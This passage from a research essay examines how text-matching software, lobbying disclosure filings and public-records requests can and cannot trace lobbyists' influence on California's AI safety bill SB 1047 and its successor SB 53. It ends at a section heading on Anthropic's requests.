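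Wilkerson and colleagues labelled examples of boilerplate by hand and trained a classifier to recognise it, which it did with 86 percent accuracy. Linder and colleagues avoided the labelling by reducing each score according to how ordinary the matching language was:

S* = S × (1 − c)

S is the original score, and c is the average cosine similarity between the matching text and 1,000 other matches picked at random. If S is 100 and c is 0.3, the adjusted score would be 70.

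Deciding what counts as boilerplate is partly a policy judgement. Wilkerson and colleagues counted standard provisions that require reports or protect whistleblowers as boilerplate, because these are usually peripheral to a bill. But companies fought over both incident reports and whistleblower protections in SB 1047. A filter built on the same assumption might discard matches that a researcher studying that bill most wants to see.

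The last step is to read the matches. In a study by Wilkerson and colleagues, three people read 3,400 matches and judged whether each contained a shared policy idea, meaning a similar grant of legal authority. They agreed more than 90 percent of the time and found a shared idea in only about 16 percent of the matches.

Researchers can also use these judgements to measure how well the software works. Precision is the share of flagged matches that are correct, and recall is the share of true matches that the software flags. At the cutoff of 1,046, Wilkerson and colleagues measured precision of 65 percent and recall of 97.3 percent. Most of the wrong matches were boilerplate that the classifier had missed, and the researchers labelled another 2,000 alignments to improve it.

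The recall figure is too high because the sample came from the top half of the alignments, all of which had already passed the ten-word filter. The sample therefore excluded ideas that a drafter had thoroughly reworded, and the figure doesn't count the software's failures to detect them.

### Bills that borrow from other bills

Wilkerson and colleagues used their method to trace the language of the Affordable Care Act, the health reform that Congress passed in 2010. Of its 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which became law. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of those bills, although every Republican in Congress opposed the Act.

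One match involved a rule that large employers must give nursing mothers time and a private place to express milk. The same language appeared in identical bills by Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Carolyn Maloney, neither of which was on the Congressional Research Service's official list of related bills. The software found the connection, but a statement on Maloney's website is much better evidence of what it meant, because it confirmed that their proposal had gone into the Act.

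Linder and colleagues compared each of about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015 with the 500 bills a search engine ranked most similar. Of the roughly 225 million pairs from different states, about 1.3 million scored above 100 and 43,000 above 1,000.

They tested the scores on 1,000 bills from lists in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills by policy. High scores reliably indicated that two bills were on the same list, but most pairs on the same list did not score highly. On a combined measure of precision and recall, where a perfect method would score 1, Smith-Waterman scored 0.17, cosine similarity 0.15 and random guessing 0.06. Smith-Waterman was only slightly better than cosine similarity, and it is much slower. The test measured only whether shared wording indicates similar policy. It did not show whether one bill was copied from another, because two bills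 can be on the same list without either drafter having seen the other.

### Bills that borrow from lobby groups

Matches are more useful for attribution when an interest group is known to have written one of the texts. The Legislative Influence Detector searched the same collection of state bills for passages from 2,400 model bills, ready-made texts that groups offer to legislators. Burgess, Giraudy and colleagues (2016), in *The Legislative Influence Detector*, reported 14,137 matches between model bills and state bills, and 45,405 between state bills. In one case, most of a passage in a 2015 Wisconsin abortion bill matched a 2012 Louisiana bill almost word for word.

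Experts labelled 165 bills for copied text, and the developers tested which weights best separated the copied pairs from the rest of the 13,530 possible pairs. The best weights were 3, −2 and −3, which Linder and colleagues then adopted. This testing makes the weights less arbitrary, but 165 bills may not represent every field of law.

Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and Konstantin Kashin studied one source of model bills, the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings companies and conservative state legislators together to write them. *Whose Bills?*, Hertel-Fernandez's dissertation (2016), describes how they compared nearly 1,000 ALEC models with 2.4 million state bills and resolutions from the mid-1990s to 2013. They measured overlap in two- and three-word sequences, added information on each bill's topic, and trained a classifier to recognise bills derived from ALEC's. They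 used 312 model bills from left-wing groups as examples of bills ALEC had not written.

*Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* estimated that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from ALEC's model bills. These were less than 1 percent of all bills, but the enacted ones included more than 400 on education and more than 400 on health care.

Treating those matches as influence assumes that legislators would have written something different if ALEC had not existed. Hertel-Fernandez calls this "an untestable assumption" and leaves readers to judge it. He argues that the counts still usefully describe how far the group's proposals spread, which seems right.

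In 2019 USA Today and The Arizona Republic published the results of a larger search, which compared more than 2,100 model bills with nearly a million bills, most of them introduced between 2010 and October 2018. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation, published an account of the method. A dozen reporters collected the models from websites, news coverage and interviews. The software compared a model with a bill only if they shared a keyword, such as "guns", and then looked for a shared string of at least six words, after reducing each word to its stem. It scored each pair out of 100, based on the length of the longest shared string, the number of shared strings of at least five words, and the number of shared strings of at least ten words.

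The journalists cited only bills that scored at least 80, and estimated that legislators had probably copied another 10,000 that scored lower. Joe Walsh, who helped create the Legislative Influence Detector, praised the scoring as clear and easy to explain. That helps in journalism, but the published account gives no precision or recall, so readers can't tell how often a bill that scored at least 80 hadn't been copied.

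All these searches require the source text. Groups keep many of their model bills private, and a bill copied from an unknown text looks original. In *Prototype Synthesis for Model Laws*, Burgess, Giraudy and Adar tried to address this with LobbyBack, a program that groups similar bills and reconstructs the text they seem to share. The University of Michigan School of Information reported that 360 of more than 1,800 known model bills matched such groups. A reconstruction can suggest that a hidden source exists, but it can't show who wrote it.

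### Matching amendments in the European Parliament

The German website LobbyPlag dealt with a case closer to SB 1047, in which lobbyists wanted to change an existing bill. While the European Parliament was debating its data-protection regulation in 2013, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems noticed that some proposed amendments resembled papers from Amazon, eBay and other lobbyists. Members of the Parliament often could not remember their own amendments, according to Privacy International's *Amazon and eBay lobbyists found to be writing EU data protection law*.

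LobbyPlag put the lobbyists' papers and the amendments side by side, and volunteers helped compare them. The Daily Dot counted 64 cases of identical text on the site. *Data Protection Regulation*, a briefing by the digital rights group Open Rights Group, gave the share of amendments containing lobbyists' wording for three members. The highest was 25 percent, for Malcolm Harbour, a British member.

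LobbyPlag could also match deletions. Techdirt's *How Lobbyists' Changes To EU Data Protection Regulation Were Copied Word-For-Word* explains that some members proposed deleting exactly what companies had asked them to delete. LobbyPlag could find these cases because it compared requested changes with proposed changes. Smith-Waterman can't find them by comparing a letter with a finished law, because the law no longer contains the deleted words.

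Matching text is good evidence that a member's amendment took its wording from a lobbyist, but the Parliament did not have to adopt these proposed amendments. In *Lobby In/Policy Out?*, Hildén (2021) went further by comparing position papers with successive versions of the regulation, and concluded that interest groups had been the first to introduce some of its key concepts. This approach can catch an idea that lawmakers took up in different words, but it does not prove that they got the idea from the group that proposed it first.

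### Embeddings and language models

Newer methods can detect similar meaning as well as similar words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a sentence, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Researchers can compare these lists using cosine similarity to find paraphrases that share few words with the original.

*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) applies both approaches to official guidance on using AI in schools, a subject fairly close to AI legislation. The researchers counted shared strings of 5, 8 and 10 words, then used embeddings to count similar sentences, treating a similarity of 0.80 as a close paraphrase, 0.90 as a near-duplicate and 0.98 as verbatim. One example of copying involves a template from the organisation TeachAI and the guidance of West Virginia and Utah. The charts show how much text each pair of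 documents shares but, by design, not who copied whom.

An embedding search with a low similarity threshold finds documents on the same subject rather than copies. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes CongressRA, a language-model agent that searches summaries of federal bills. Its example query on immigration reform, with a threshold of 0.4, returned 100 bills. The results are useful as a reading list, but they aren't evidence that the bills had a common author.

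Scoring AI bills by topic has the same limitation. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) scores AI laws and proposals on ten topics, and two federal proposals, the AI Overwatch Act and the GAIN AI Act, differ by at most 0.01 on each. Such close scores are a good reason to compare the bills' wording, but two people writing separately about the same problem could produce bills with equally similar scores.

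### What the method could find in SB 1047

Text matching is poorly suited to Anthropic's letter, which mostly describes changes in prose instead of supplying replacement clauses. Two of the letter's most informative links to the enrolled bill, "reasonable care" and "$10 million", are only two words long. The changes on uniform pricing and perjury mostly removed text, which left little for software to match. A reader could therefore infer almost nothing from a low score about whether the letter had any effect.

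A high score could be just as misleading. People who write about a bill tend to quote it, so a letter may match the final law in passages that nobody changed. To avoid this, a researcher could search the letters for only the words added between 3 July and the enrolled version. Wilkerson and colleagues similarly recommend looking at how a bill in Congress changed after its introduction and whether the changes match proposals that others had already made.

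The search should also include the bill's earlier versions. Otherwise, a researcher might credit the whole reasonable-care clause to a letter from July, even though its factors were moved from the bill's jury-instruction provisions. A line-by-line comparison might show this move as a deletion and an unrelated addition, but local alignment could match the two passages by their shared wording.

Statutes and standards documents are promising too, because drafters often copy definitions closely. The February definition of AI, for instance, took a ten-word phrase from a federal statute. Later bills on frontier AI should match SB 1047 even more closely, since their drafters could start from its text.

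Settings that suit a million bills would miss much of this. Wiener's February press release and Economic Security California Action's letter share a nine-word phrase about "cloud-computing companies", or ten words if the cleaning step splits "cloud-computing". The newspapers' six-word test would catch it, but the filter that Wilkerson and colleagues used would miss it unless the documents shared other long passages. SB 1047's record is small enough for a researcher to search for strings of five or six words and read every result.

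### Redrafting, common sources and the direction of copying

Software misses real borrowing mainly because of redrafting. After California's Legislative Counsel redrafts a lobbyist's clause, the clause may appear in the bill with the same effect but different words. A Wisconsin bill that Hertel-Fernandez matched to an ALEC model refers to parents of "each child with a disability", where the model refers to parents of "a student with special needs". Other passages were close enough to reveal the connection. Embeddings would help match reworded passages, but they would also match more sentences that are similar only because they concern the same subject.

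Two passages can also get a high alignment score despite an important difference. In a long passage, an edit like SB 1047's April switch from "shall" to "may" would barely lower the score. Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge that some of their matches probably contain small differences of this kind, so someone has to read the matches as well as count them.

Even an exact match may come from a common source, such as the federal definition of AI that President Biden's executive order and SB 1047 both drew on. *FindMyText* (2026), which presents a tool for finding passages in very large collections, warns that shared fragments do not by themselves establish ownership. The Legislative Counsel's standard phrasing creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

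Language models may now be another shared source of wording. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) reports a strong increase in undisclosed AI-written text in the British and Swedish parliaments, especially in the last year or two. If a lobbyist and a legislator's aide ask the same model for a clause on the same subject, they might get similar wording without seeing each other's work. The researchers did not test this, but if it happens, short matches are weaker evidence of copying in recent bills than in older ones.

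A similarity score doesn't show which text was copied from the other, because it is the same whichever document comes first. Dates help, but a publication date shows only that the text existed by then. A program that searched only dated versions of SB 1047 would place the amendments of 20 June too late, because committee staff had already printed them in their analysis. It might then wrongly identify a document from 19 June as the committee's source.

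The Affordable Care Act was an unusually easy case for Wilkerson and colleagues. The Senate inserted the health reform into an unrelated mortgage bill in late 2009, so earlier health bills could not have copied the text from there. Most laws circulate in draft for months or years, during which other legislators may borrow from them.

Leftover words can sometimes show which text came first. If a researcher found a company document that closely matched SB 1047's protocol provisions but used "policy" throughout, the bill's two stray uses of "policy" would suggest that the drafter had copied from the document. More often, researchers need an account from someone involved to establish who copied whom. Gene Whisnant, a Republican legislator in Oregon, described in a 2011 ALEC newsletter how he had taken the group's model bills on budgeting and introduced them under his own name.

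## What lobbying disclosures and released records can show

Comparing letters with amendments requires a document recording what someone wanted, and many organisations that lobbied on SB 1047 published no such document. Those that paid lobbyists had to report it to the state every quarter, so the filings can identify participants who don't appear in the letters. The filings contain much less about what those participants asked for.

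### Who has to report

California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) enforces the state's lobbying rules. Its *Lobbying Manual* (2019) distinguishes lobbyists, lobbying firms, lobbyist employers or coalitions, and "$5,000 filers", which have no lobbyist but spend at least that much in a quarter to influence state decisions.

An organisation with a lobbyist on its staff must register. The usual test, according to Alliance for Justice (2023), which advises nonprofits, is whether an employee spends at least a third of a month's working hours trying to influence legislation through direct communication with state officials. For someone working full-time, that is about 45 hours, including preparation and travel. An organisation that only hires outside firms doesn't have to register, as LegalFina's *Section § 86100* explains, but it must still keep records and file quarterly reports.

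A researcher who spends two afternoons explaining computing thresholds to a senator's staff may affect the text of a technical bill more than a full-time lobbyist does, yet not qualify as a lobbyist under the time test.

Some small filers are also missing from the online records. In an example from the FPPC's *Lobbying Manual*, a company that pays its in-house lobbyists $2,000 in its first quarter files only on paper. It must file electronically from the next quarter, when it pays them $6,000.

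### What is in a quarterly report

The chart in the California Secretary of State's *Lobbying Disclosure* shows that lobbying firms and their clients file separate reports. A firm uses Form 625, which is available on Justia, to list each client, the bills it lobbied on for that client and the payments it received. The client uses Form 635 to report the bills it lobbied on and the payments it made. The same fee appears in both reports, so a researcher who adds them together will count it twice.

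The client's form, the FPPC's *Report of Lobbyist Employer or Report of Lobbying Coalition* (2016), begins with the legislative and agency actions the organisation "actively lobbied" during the quarter. Most filers give only bill numbers. Filers then report what they paid their own lobbyists and outside firms, and any "other payments to influence". According to the regulation republished by GreenInfo Network, these include payments for expert witnesses and for the expenses of employees who aren't lobbyists.

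Some reported amounts are estimates. The FPPC's *Lobbying Manual* gives the example of an organisation that reviews its past records, then assigns 15 percent of its overhead to lobbying in each of the first three quarters and none in the fourth.

Since 2016, filers have had to name anyone who received more than $2,500 of these other payments in a quarter, according to the law firm Nossaman's *Spotlight on Lobbyist Employers* (2016). Before that, they reported only a total, which could hide spending on an advertising campaign. Coalitions must also report how much each member paid them, according to GreenInfo Network's *California Regulations § 18616.4*.

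Filers don't have to report their position on a bill, the wording they want or how much they spent on each bill. CalMatters points out that they also don't have to disclose which offices or staff they met, or which lobbyist worked on which bill. According to Alliance for Justice, the state audits a random quarter of registered organisations each cycle. But even an accurate report can leave out everything a researcher needs to explain an amendment.

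The timing of lobbying reports is also a problem. Reports for July to September are due at the end of October. In 2024 that was a month after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and two months after the legislature finished amending it.

### Federal reports and stricter states

Organisations that lobby Congress file quarterly reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Outside firms report their income from each client, while organisations that lobby for themselves report their expenses. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026) is an example of the form.

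| Information | California | Federal |
|---|---|---|
| Bills lobbied | Yes, often only numbers | Yes, grouped by issue, often with a description |
| Total for the quarter | Yes | Yes, rounded to $10,000 |
| Amount spent on each bill | No | No |
| Position on each bill | Optional | Optional |
| Wording requested | No | No |
| Officials contacted | Not individual offices | House, Senate or agency, not individual offices |
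| Lobbyists' work | Not linked to bills | Lobbyists named for each issue |

The federal descriptions can be more informative than a bill number. One filing republished by ProPublica lists the AI Labeling Act of 2023 and work on "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence". But it doesn't show whether the client wanted the bill passed, changed or stopped. ProPublica also warns that it is hard to work out how much an organisation spent on a particular engagement.

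Some states require more. Massachusetts lobbyists must report their clients' positions on bills, and Iowa lobbyists declare whether they are for, against or undecided. Wisconsin requires organisations to estimate how they divided their lobbying time among the matters that took up most of it. With a rule like Wisconsin's, researchers could at least tell whether SB 1047 was a company's main lobbying concern in a quarter or one of many.

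### Who reported lobbying on SB 1047

California publishes lobbying reports in a database called Cal-Access, and the political reference service California Target Book groups them by bill. The table below combines its results for three technology bills of 2024: *SB 892*, on the state's purchases of automated systems; *SB 1327*, a proposed tax to support local news; and *AB 1008*, on personal information. It shows which filers also listed SB 1047, but omits organisations that listed SB 1047 and none of these three. The fees cover all of the outside firms' work for the client from July to September.

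| Organisation | Quarters in which it or its firms listed SB 1047 | Third-quarter fees to firms listing SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | April–June to October–December 2024 | $252,000, five firms |
| Meta | January–March to July–September | $48,000 |
| Microsoft | April–June, July–September | None found |
| IBM | April–June, July–September | $28,000 |
| Chamber of Progress | January–March to July–September | $45,000 |
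| Computer & Communications Industry Association | April–June, July–September | None found |
| California Chamber of Commerce | July–September | $15,000 |
| Association of National Advertisers | January–March to July–September | None found |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group | April–June, July–September | None found |
| Pearson (education) | January–March to July–September | $42,000 |
| Thomson Reuters | January–March to July–September | $8,000 |
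| Socure (identity checks) | April–June, July–September | $15,000 |
| California Land Title Association | April–June, July–September | None found |
| Workday; RELX | July–September | None found |
| TechEquity Collaborative | July–September 2024, January–March 2025 | None found |

The list includes companies that rarely came up in the public debate over SB 1047, such as Pearson and Thomson Reuters. The filings don't show whether these companies were worried about the bill's effect on their products or their lobbyists were just following every AI bill.

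The fees total $453,000, but that isn't what these organisations spent on SB 1047, because every firm in the table also listed other bills for the same client. IBM's firm listed the fewest bills, three, and its $28,000 fee is the most IBM could have paid it for work on SB 1047 that quarter. IBM may have spent more on its own staff. Amazon's five firms received about 27 percent of the $918,000 that CalMatters reported as the company's total lobbying spending for those months, and their work also covered matters such as alcohol policy.

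Amazon hired one firm, Carter, Wetch & Associates, that listed only SB 1327, so the firm's fees of $60,000 in the second quarter and $30,000 in the third can reasonably be assigned to that bill. No firm in the table has fees that can be assigned as easily to SB 1047.

Absence from these lists is weak evidence that an organization didn't lobby on a bill. Google doesn't appear in the results for SB 1327, although it paid millions to groups that advertised against the bill. It may have listed its bills in an attachment, which Form 635 allows. The table also omits OpenAI, Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz and SB 1047's three sponsors, but any of them could have listed SB 1047 without listing the other three bills. OpenAI had hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*.

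Entries in lobbying reports need checking. Filers evidently reuse old lists, so a bill number in a report doesn't prove that anyone lobbied on that bill in that quarter. Amazon listed SB 1047 for October to December, after the veto, and one of its lobbying firms repeated its list from the previous quarter. TechEquity's report for early 2025 contains the same long list as its report for the previous summer, including a bill that appears twice. Workday gave the wrong chamber for two Assembly bills, listing them as "SB 2930" and "SB 3211".

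A bill number in a lobbying report doesn't always identify the subject, because legislators can replace a bill's contents. In 2023, zoos, solar companies and water agencies reported lobbying on AB 1008, and several mentioned the western Joshua tree. The bill's author replaced its contents in June 2024, and that summer advertisers and technology companies listed AB 1008 because it now concerned personal information. A researcher who counted every organisation that listed the bill would wrongly include the zoos among those lobbying on data privacy.

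Some filers disclose more than they have to. The California Land Title Association gives its position on each bill. It opposed SB 1047 in both the second and third quarters, but went from opposing AB 1008 in the second to neutral in the third. AB 1008's authors and committees amended it in July and August, so a researcher has good reason to compare the versions. In the second quarter, the California Taxpayers Association listed two items beginning with "RN", the prefix for the Legislative Counsel's drafting requests. It was apparently lobbying on texts that had no bill number yet, which outsiders would otherwise have little chance of discovering.

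Quarterly dates are also too coarse to link lobbying to a particular version of SB 1047. BillSponsor lists six versions published between April and June. Meta's report for those months could reflect lobbying on any of them, or on the bill as a whole without seeking a particular amendment.

### Google's $10.7 million

Google's lobbying payments show how badly a quarterly total can mislead. Google reported $10.7 million in payments for July to September 2024, the quarter in which Wiener made his August amendments to SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. This was 41 times Google's average for the previous two quarters. Because Google opposed the bill, the increase could easily be mistaken for spending to defeat it.

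CalMatters traced the money and found a different explanation. Google had paid $7 million to the Computer & Communications Industry Association and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association. Both groups ran advertisements against SB 1327 and AB 886, which would have made large platforms pay towards journalism. Almost all of the groups' spending that quarter went to advertising firms in Washington.

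These two payments account for 91 percent of Google's total. The Taxpayers Association didn't list SB 1047. The industry association listed it along with 24 other bills, so it could have used some of Google's money to oppose SB 1047, but CalMatters reported only the journalism advertisements.

That leaves about $950,000 for everything else. Google listed more than 30 bills, as well as the governor's office and several state agencies. Splitting the remainder equally between 30 bills gives about $32,000 each, but companies don't lobby equally on every bill, so the amount spent on SB 1047 could be anywhere from close to nothing to several hundred thousand dollars.

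Wiener thought Google had concentrated on the journalism bills. He told CalMatters that the company's lobbying against SB 1047 "was not a tidal wave of activity" and was mostly online and on social media. He would have heard from colleagues if Google's lobbyists had been visiting them, but he was less well placed to know what the company told the governor.

The payments to the two groups also inflate statewide totals. CalMatters calculated that organisations spent about $540 million on lobbying in California in 2024, including nearly $168 million in the third quarter. Some of that money is counted twice, such as the $7 million that passed between Google and the industry association, because both had to report it. CalMatters couldn't remove such duplicates because the data don't distinguish a payment to another lobbyist employer from one to a consultant.

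A high lobbying total may have nothing to do with a bill. The utility PacifiCorp, which was lobbying for a rate increase, spent more than $13.4 million in 2024 and took no public position on any legislation.

### Linking lobbying to outcomes

To find out whether lobbying works, researchers need to combine the filings with organisations' positions on bills and the bills' outcomes. CalMatters did this using positions recorded in its own database. It counted a success when an organisation supported a bill that passed the legislature or opposed one that failed there, and found that corporate lobbying succeeded about 60 percent of the time.

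Because the legislature passed SB 1047, this method counts the bill's supporters as successful and its opponents as unsuccessful, even though the veto gave the opponents what they wanted. In the same article, CalMatters wrote that Google "got its way" on AI regulation. The method also ignores amendments, so a company that opposed SB 1047 throughout but obtained a weaker version would get the same score as one that obtained nothing.

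Academic studies have struggled to find a simple relationship between money and results. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues picked lobbyists at random from federal disclosure reports, asked them which issue they had worked on most recently, and then followed 98 issues over four years. Policy stayed the same on about 60 percent of the issues, and the side with more resources was only slightly more likely to win. Lobbyists often work to prevent change, and well-funded groups were often on both sides.

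In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, Kang (2016) studied energy bills in the Congress of 2007 and 2008 and estimated that lobbying spending had a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but that its average return was over 130 percent. The two findings are compatible because the policies were worth so much. If a law is worth $1 billion to a company, increasing its chance of passing by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $1 million.

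Both studies examine whether policies changed, and neither can show who shaped a particular clause. Their results can also be distorted because organisations choose what to lobby on. Lobbying can look ineffective when a company spends heavily because a bill that would hurt it is likely to pass, and powerful when a company joins a fight that is already nearly won.

### Influence outside the filings

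A company can oppose a bill through a trade association without listing the bill in its own lobbying reports. Apple's reports for the second and third quarters of 2024 don't list SB 1047, but Chamber of Progress listed it in three consecutive quarters. Apple, Google and Amazon all help fund that group, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. This doesn't show that Apple wanted SB 1047 defeated, because trade associations take positions that some of their members don't care about. They may do so partly to spare individual members the publicity.

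Public campaigns also leave an incomplete record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis of SB 1047 lists 41 supporters and nine opponents, all associations. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reports that by late summer more than 150 organisations and individuals had come out against the bill, outnumbering supporters by more than three to one. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, said that venture capital firms had mobilised a network of AI companies. Klein had an obvious interest in making the opposition look organised from above, but the change in the numbers is consistent with his account.

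Andreessen Horowitz was the most prominent of those firms. *Lies and deception*, Lovely's critical account of its campaign, reports that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist, urged voters to contact their representatives and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill. A filing could record the lobbyist's fee, but not why the firm hired this particular lobbyist or whether a politician who wrote to Wiener had spoken to the firm first.

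The filings become more useful when a researcher also knows what a company wanted. In the same session, Josh Lowenthal, a Democrat in the Assembly, proposed fines of up to $1 million for social media companies that harmed children. Lobbying reports showed that Meta, Snap and trade groups were working on the bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee then reduced the fines and made them harder to impose, in amendments that Pluribus News found "hewed closely to Meta's recommendations". Lowenthal thought the amendments had "completely changed" the bill's intent, and shelved it. The reports identify Meta as a participant, but a researcher needs its recommendations to compare what it wanted with the amendments.

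### AI lobbying and political spending since SB 1047

AI companies have spent much more on lobbying since 2024. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That included $37.2 million in the last quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, while OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the largest increases. Like Google's quarterly total, these figures may include lobbying on other subjects, since one contract can cover several.

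In August 2025, Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* reported that Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator were backing an effort to persuade New York's governor to veto an AI safety bill. The two firms also led a coalition called the American Innovators Network. Tech Policy Press found that the coalition had spent more than $50,000 on advertising in three months while it fought a California bill on children's use of AI companions.

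Much larger sums have gone into political committees, which spend on elections and report that spending under campaign finance law rather than lobbying law. Leading the Future, a group of such committees, started with at least $100 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*. Meta set up committees of its own, one for California and another to oppose AI laws across the country. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, so its account of their motives deserves some caution, but the committees must disclose their donors.

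Election spending may also lead a legislator to leave out a liability clause from the start, for fear of facing a well-funded opponent. Political committees' reports show which candidates they supported or attacked, but researchers would need evidence from the legislator to connect that spending with a missing clause.

Informal advice is harder still to trace. Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026) describe Andreessen Horowitz as a key adviser on AI to White House officials and Republican congressional aides. The firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, also sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, regards that seat as a way for him to lobby without using lobbyists, although a council member can give advice that has nothing to do with his investments. If Andreessen suggested a sentence for a federal bill at a council meeting, no quarterly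 lobbying report would have to include it.

### What records requests can add

Researchers can sometimes trace a bill's wording more closely by requesting government records. California's Legislative Open Records Act gives the public a right to inspect the legislature's documents, but its large exemptions let the legislature withhold preliminary drafts, notes, correspondence with individual members and their staff, and records held by the Legislative Counsel. The main exception is official committee files, which include written comments that organisations submit on a bill.

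Public access to a letter can therefore depend on who received it. A researcher can request amendments that a company proposed to a committee, but if the company emailed the same page to one senator's aide, the senator can keep it private. The aide's reply, which might explain why the senator accepted or rejected a clause, is also exempt. The state's separate Public Records Act similarly exempts governors' correspondence, so requests are unlikely to reveal what companies told Newsom before the veto.

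In 2023, TIME used freedom of information requests to the European Commission to obtain a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials in September 2022 about the proposed AI Act. OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as its language model GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves. It also opposed an amendment that could have put systems in that category for producing text or images that people might mistake for human work. OpenAI thought the Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content would be enough.

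In June 2023, the European Parliament approved a version of the AI Act that set separate, lighter duties for "foundation models", the large models on which other products are built. It didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. TIME concluded that OpenAI's lobbying appeared to have succeeded.

The paper is better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than a public statement would be, because it shows what the company had asked officials for in private. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already calling for AI regulation in public when TIME published the paper. The paper also came before the Parliament's vote, so it could have influenced the text.

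But Microsoft and Google had also argued that the Act should place most of the burden on companies that used AI for high-risk purposes, not on those that supplied general-purpose systems. The release of ChatGPT, two months after OpenAI sent the paper, also gave legislators their own reasons to write separate rules for general-purpose models. The final Act of 2024 kept these models out of the high-risk category but imposed extra duties on the most powerful ones. It presumed that these included any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047.

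## Following provisions into SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In August 2024 Wiener refused Anthropic's request to change SB 1047 to give developers 15 days, instead of 72 hours, to report safety incidents. Less than a year later he put a 15-day limit in his next AI safety bill, SB 53, which became law. Someone who studied only SB 1047 would count that request as a failure. Following provisions from one bill into the next can show which requests were met only in a later bill, and which were met once and then left out.

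Following provisions into later bills also adds possible explanations for a change that looks like a late victory for Anthropic. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier AI. Other companies and trade groups made their own requests, and New York's legislature passed a related bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act).

### How to trace a provision between bills

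Drafters often rename provisions between bills. SB 1047's "critical harm" became "catastrophic risk" in SB 53, and its safety and security protocol became a "frontier AI framework" in September 2025. In both July and September, the framework's definition read "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and SB 1047 had used the first five of those words. Searching only for the label would therefore miss a connection that the definition reveals.

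The best baseline is the enrolled text of the earlier bill, because it includes every amendment its author had accepted. Omissions from the new bill are harder to interpret. For example, SB 1047 would have required cloud providers to check their customers, but neither the July nor the September text of SB 53 includes that requirement, so there is no deletion whose date can be found and no hearing at which someone might have explained it.

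Minor clauses can be better evidence of copying than major ones. In August 2024 Wiener added an exemption to SB 1047 for duties that would "strictly conflict" with a developer's federal contract. Nearly the same exemption appears in SB 53's July text, and the wording is unusual enough that it was probably copied. Both bills also define AI as an "engineered or machine-based system", but the Senate Judiciary Committee had devised that wording for use in many bills, so SB 53's drafters could have taken it from any of them.

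### When SB 53 changed

The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to none in May 2025, before the bill contained any duty to publish safety plans or report incidents. The text of 8 July contained both duties. The July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduces the amendments that Wiener agreed to for the committee's hearing on 16 July. The committee considered the bill again in September and listed the changes since July (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

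| Provision | SB 1047, enrolled | SB 53, 8 July 2025 | Amendments for 16 July | SB 53, 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Same deadlines, but fewer reportable incidents |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Published safety plan | Redacted protocol that must meet the bill's standards | Protocol in "specific detail", with content up to the developer | Must also give the developer's risk thresholds | Less detailed framework, from large developers only |
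| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, 30 percent for repeats | Left blank | $1 million, or $10 million for repeats | $1 million |
| CalCompute | Consortium to plan it | Same | Same | Same |

The September list combines two rounds of amendments. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, written just after the Appropriations Committee released the bill on 29 August, reports that legislators had already deleted the audits and raised a revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. It still describes independent contractors as protected, so they probably lost that protection in the amendments of 5 September. The cut in the maximum penalty is harder to date. A floor analysis of the 2 September text from the California Legislature (2025) mentions "an unspecified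 civil penalty", but legislative staff had copied that passage from July, when the amount was blank. The same analysis begins by saying that the bill requires operators of computing clusters to collect customer information, which appears to be left over from SB 1047.

Other accounts need similar care. The Senate Rules Committee (2025) credits the amendments of 5 September with creating the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, presumably because its staff compared the new text with the version the Senate passed in May. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reports that the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk fell from 100 people to 50 on 5 September, but the Assembly committee had printed that change in July.

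On 8 September the Assembly sent the bill back to the privacy committee, which approved it three days later. The final votes were 59–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

### Anthropic's requests, a year later

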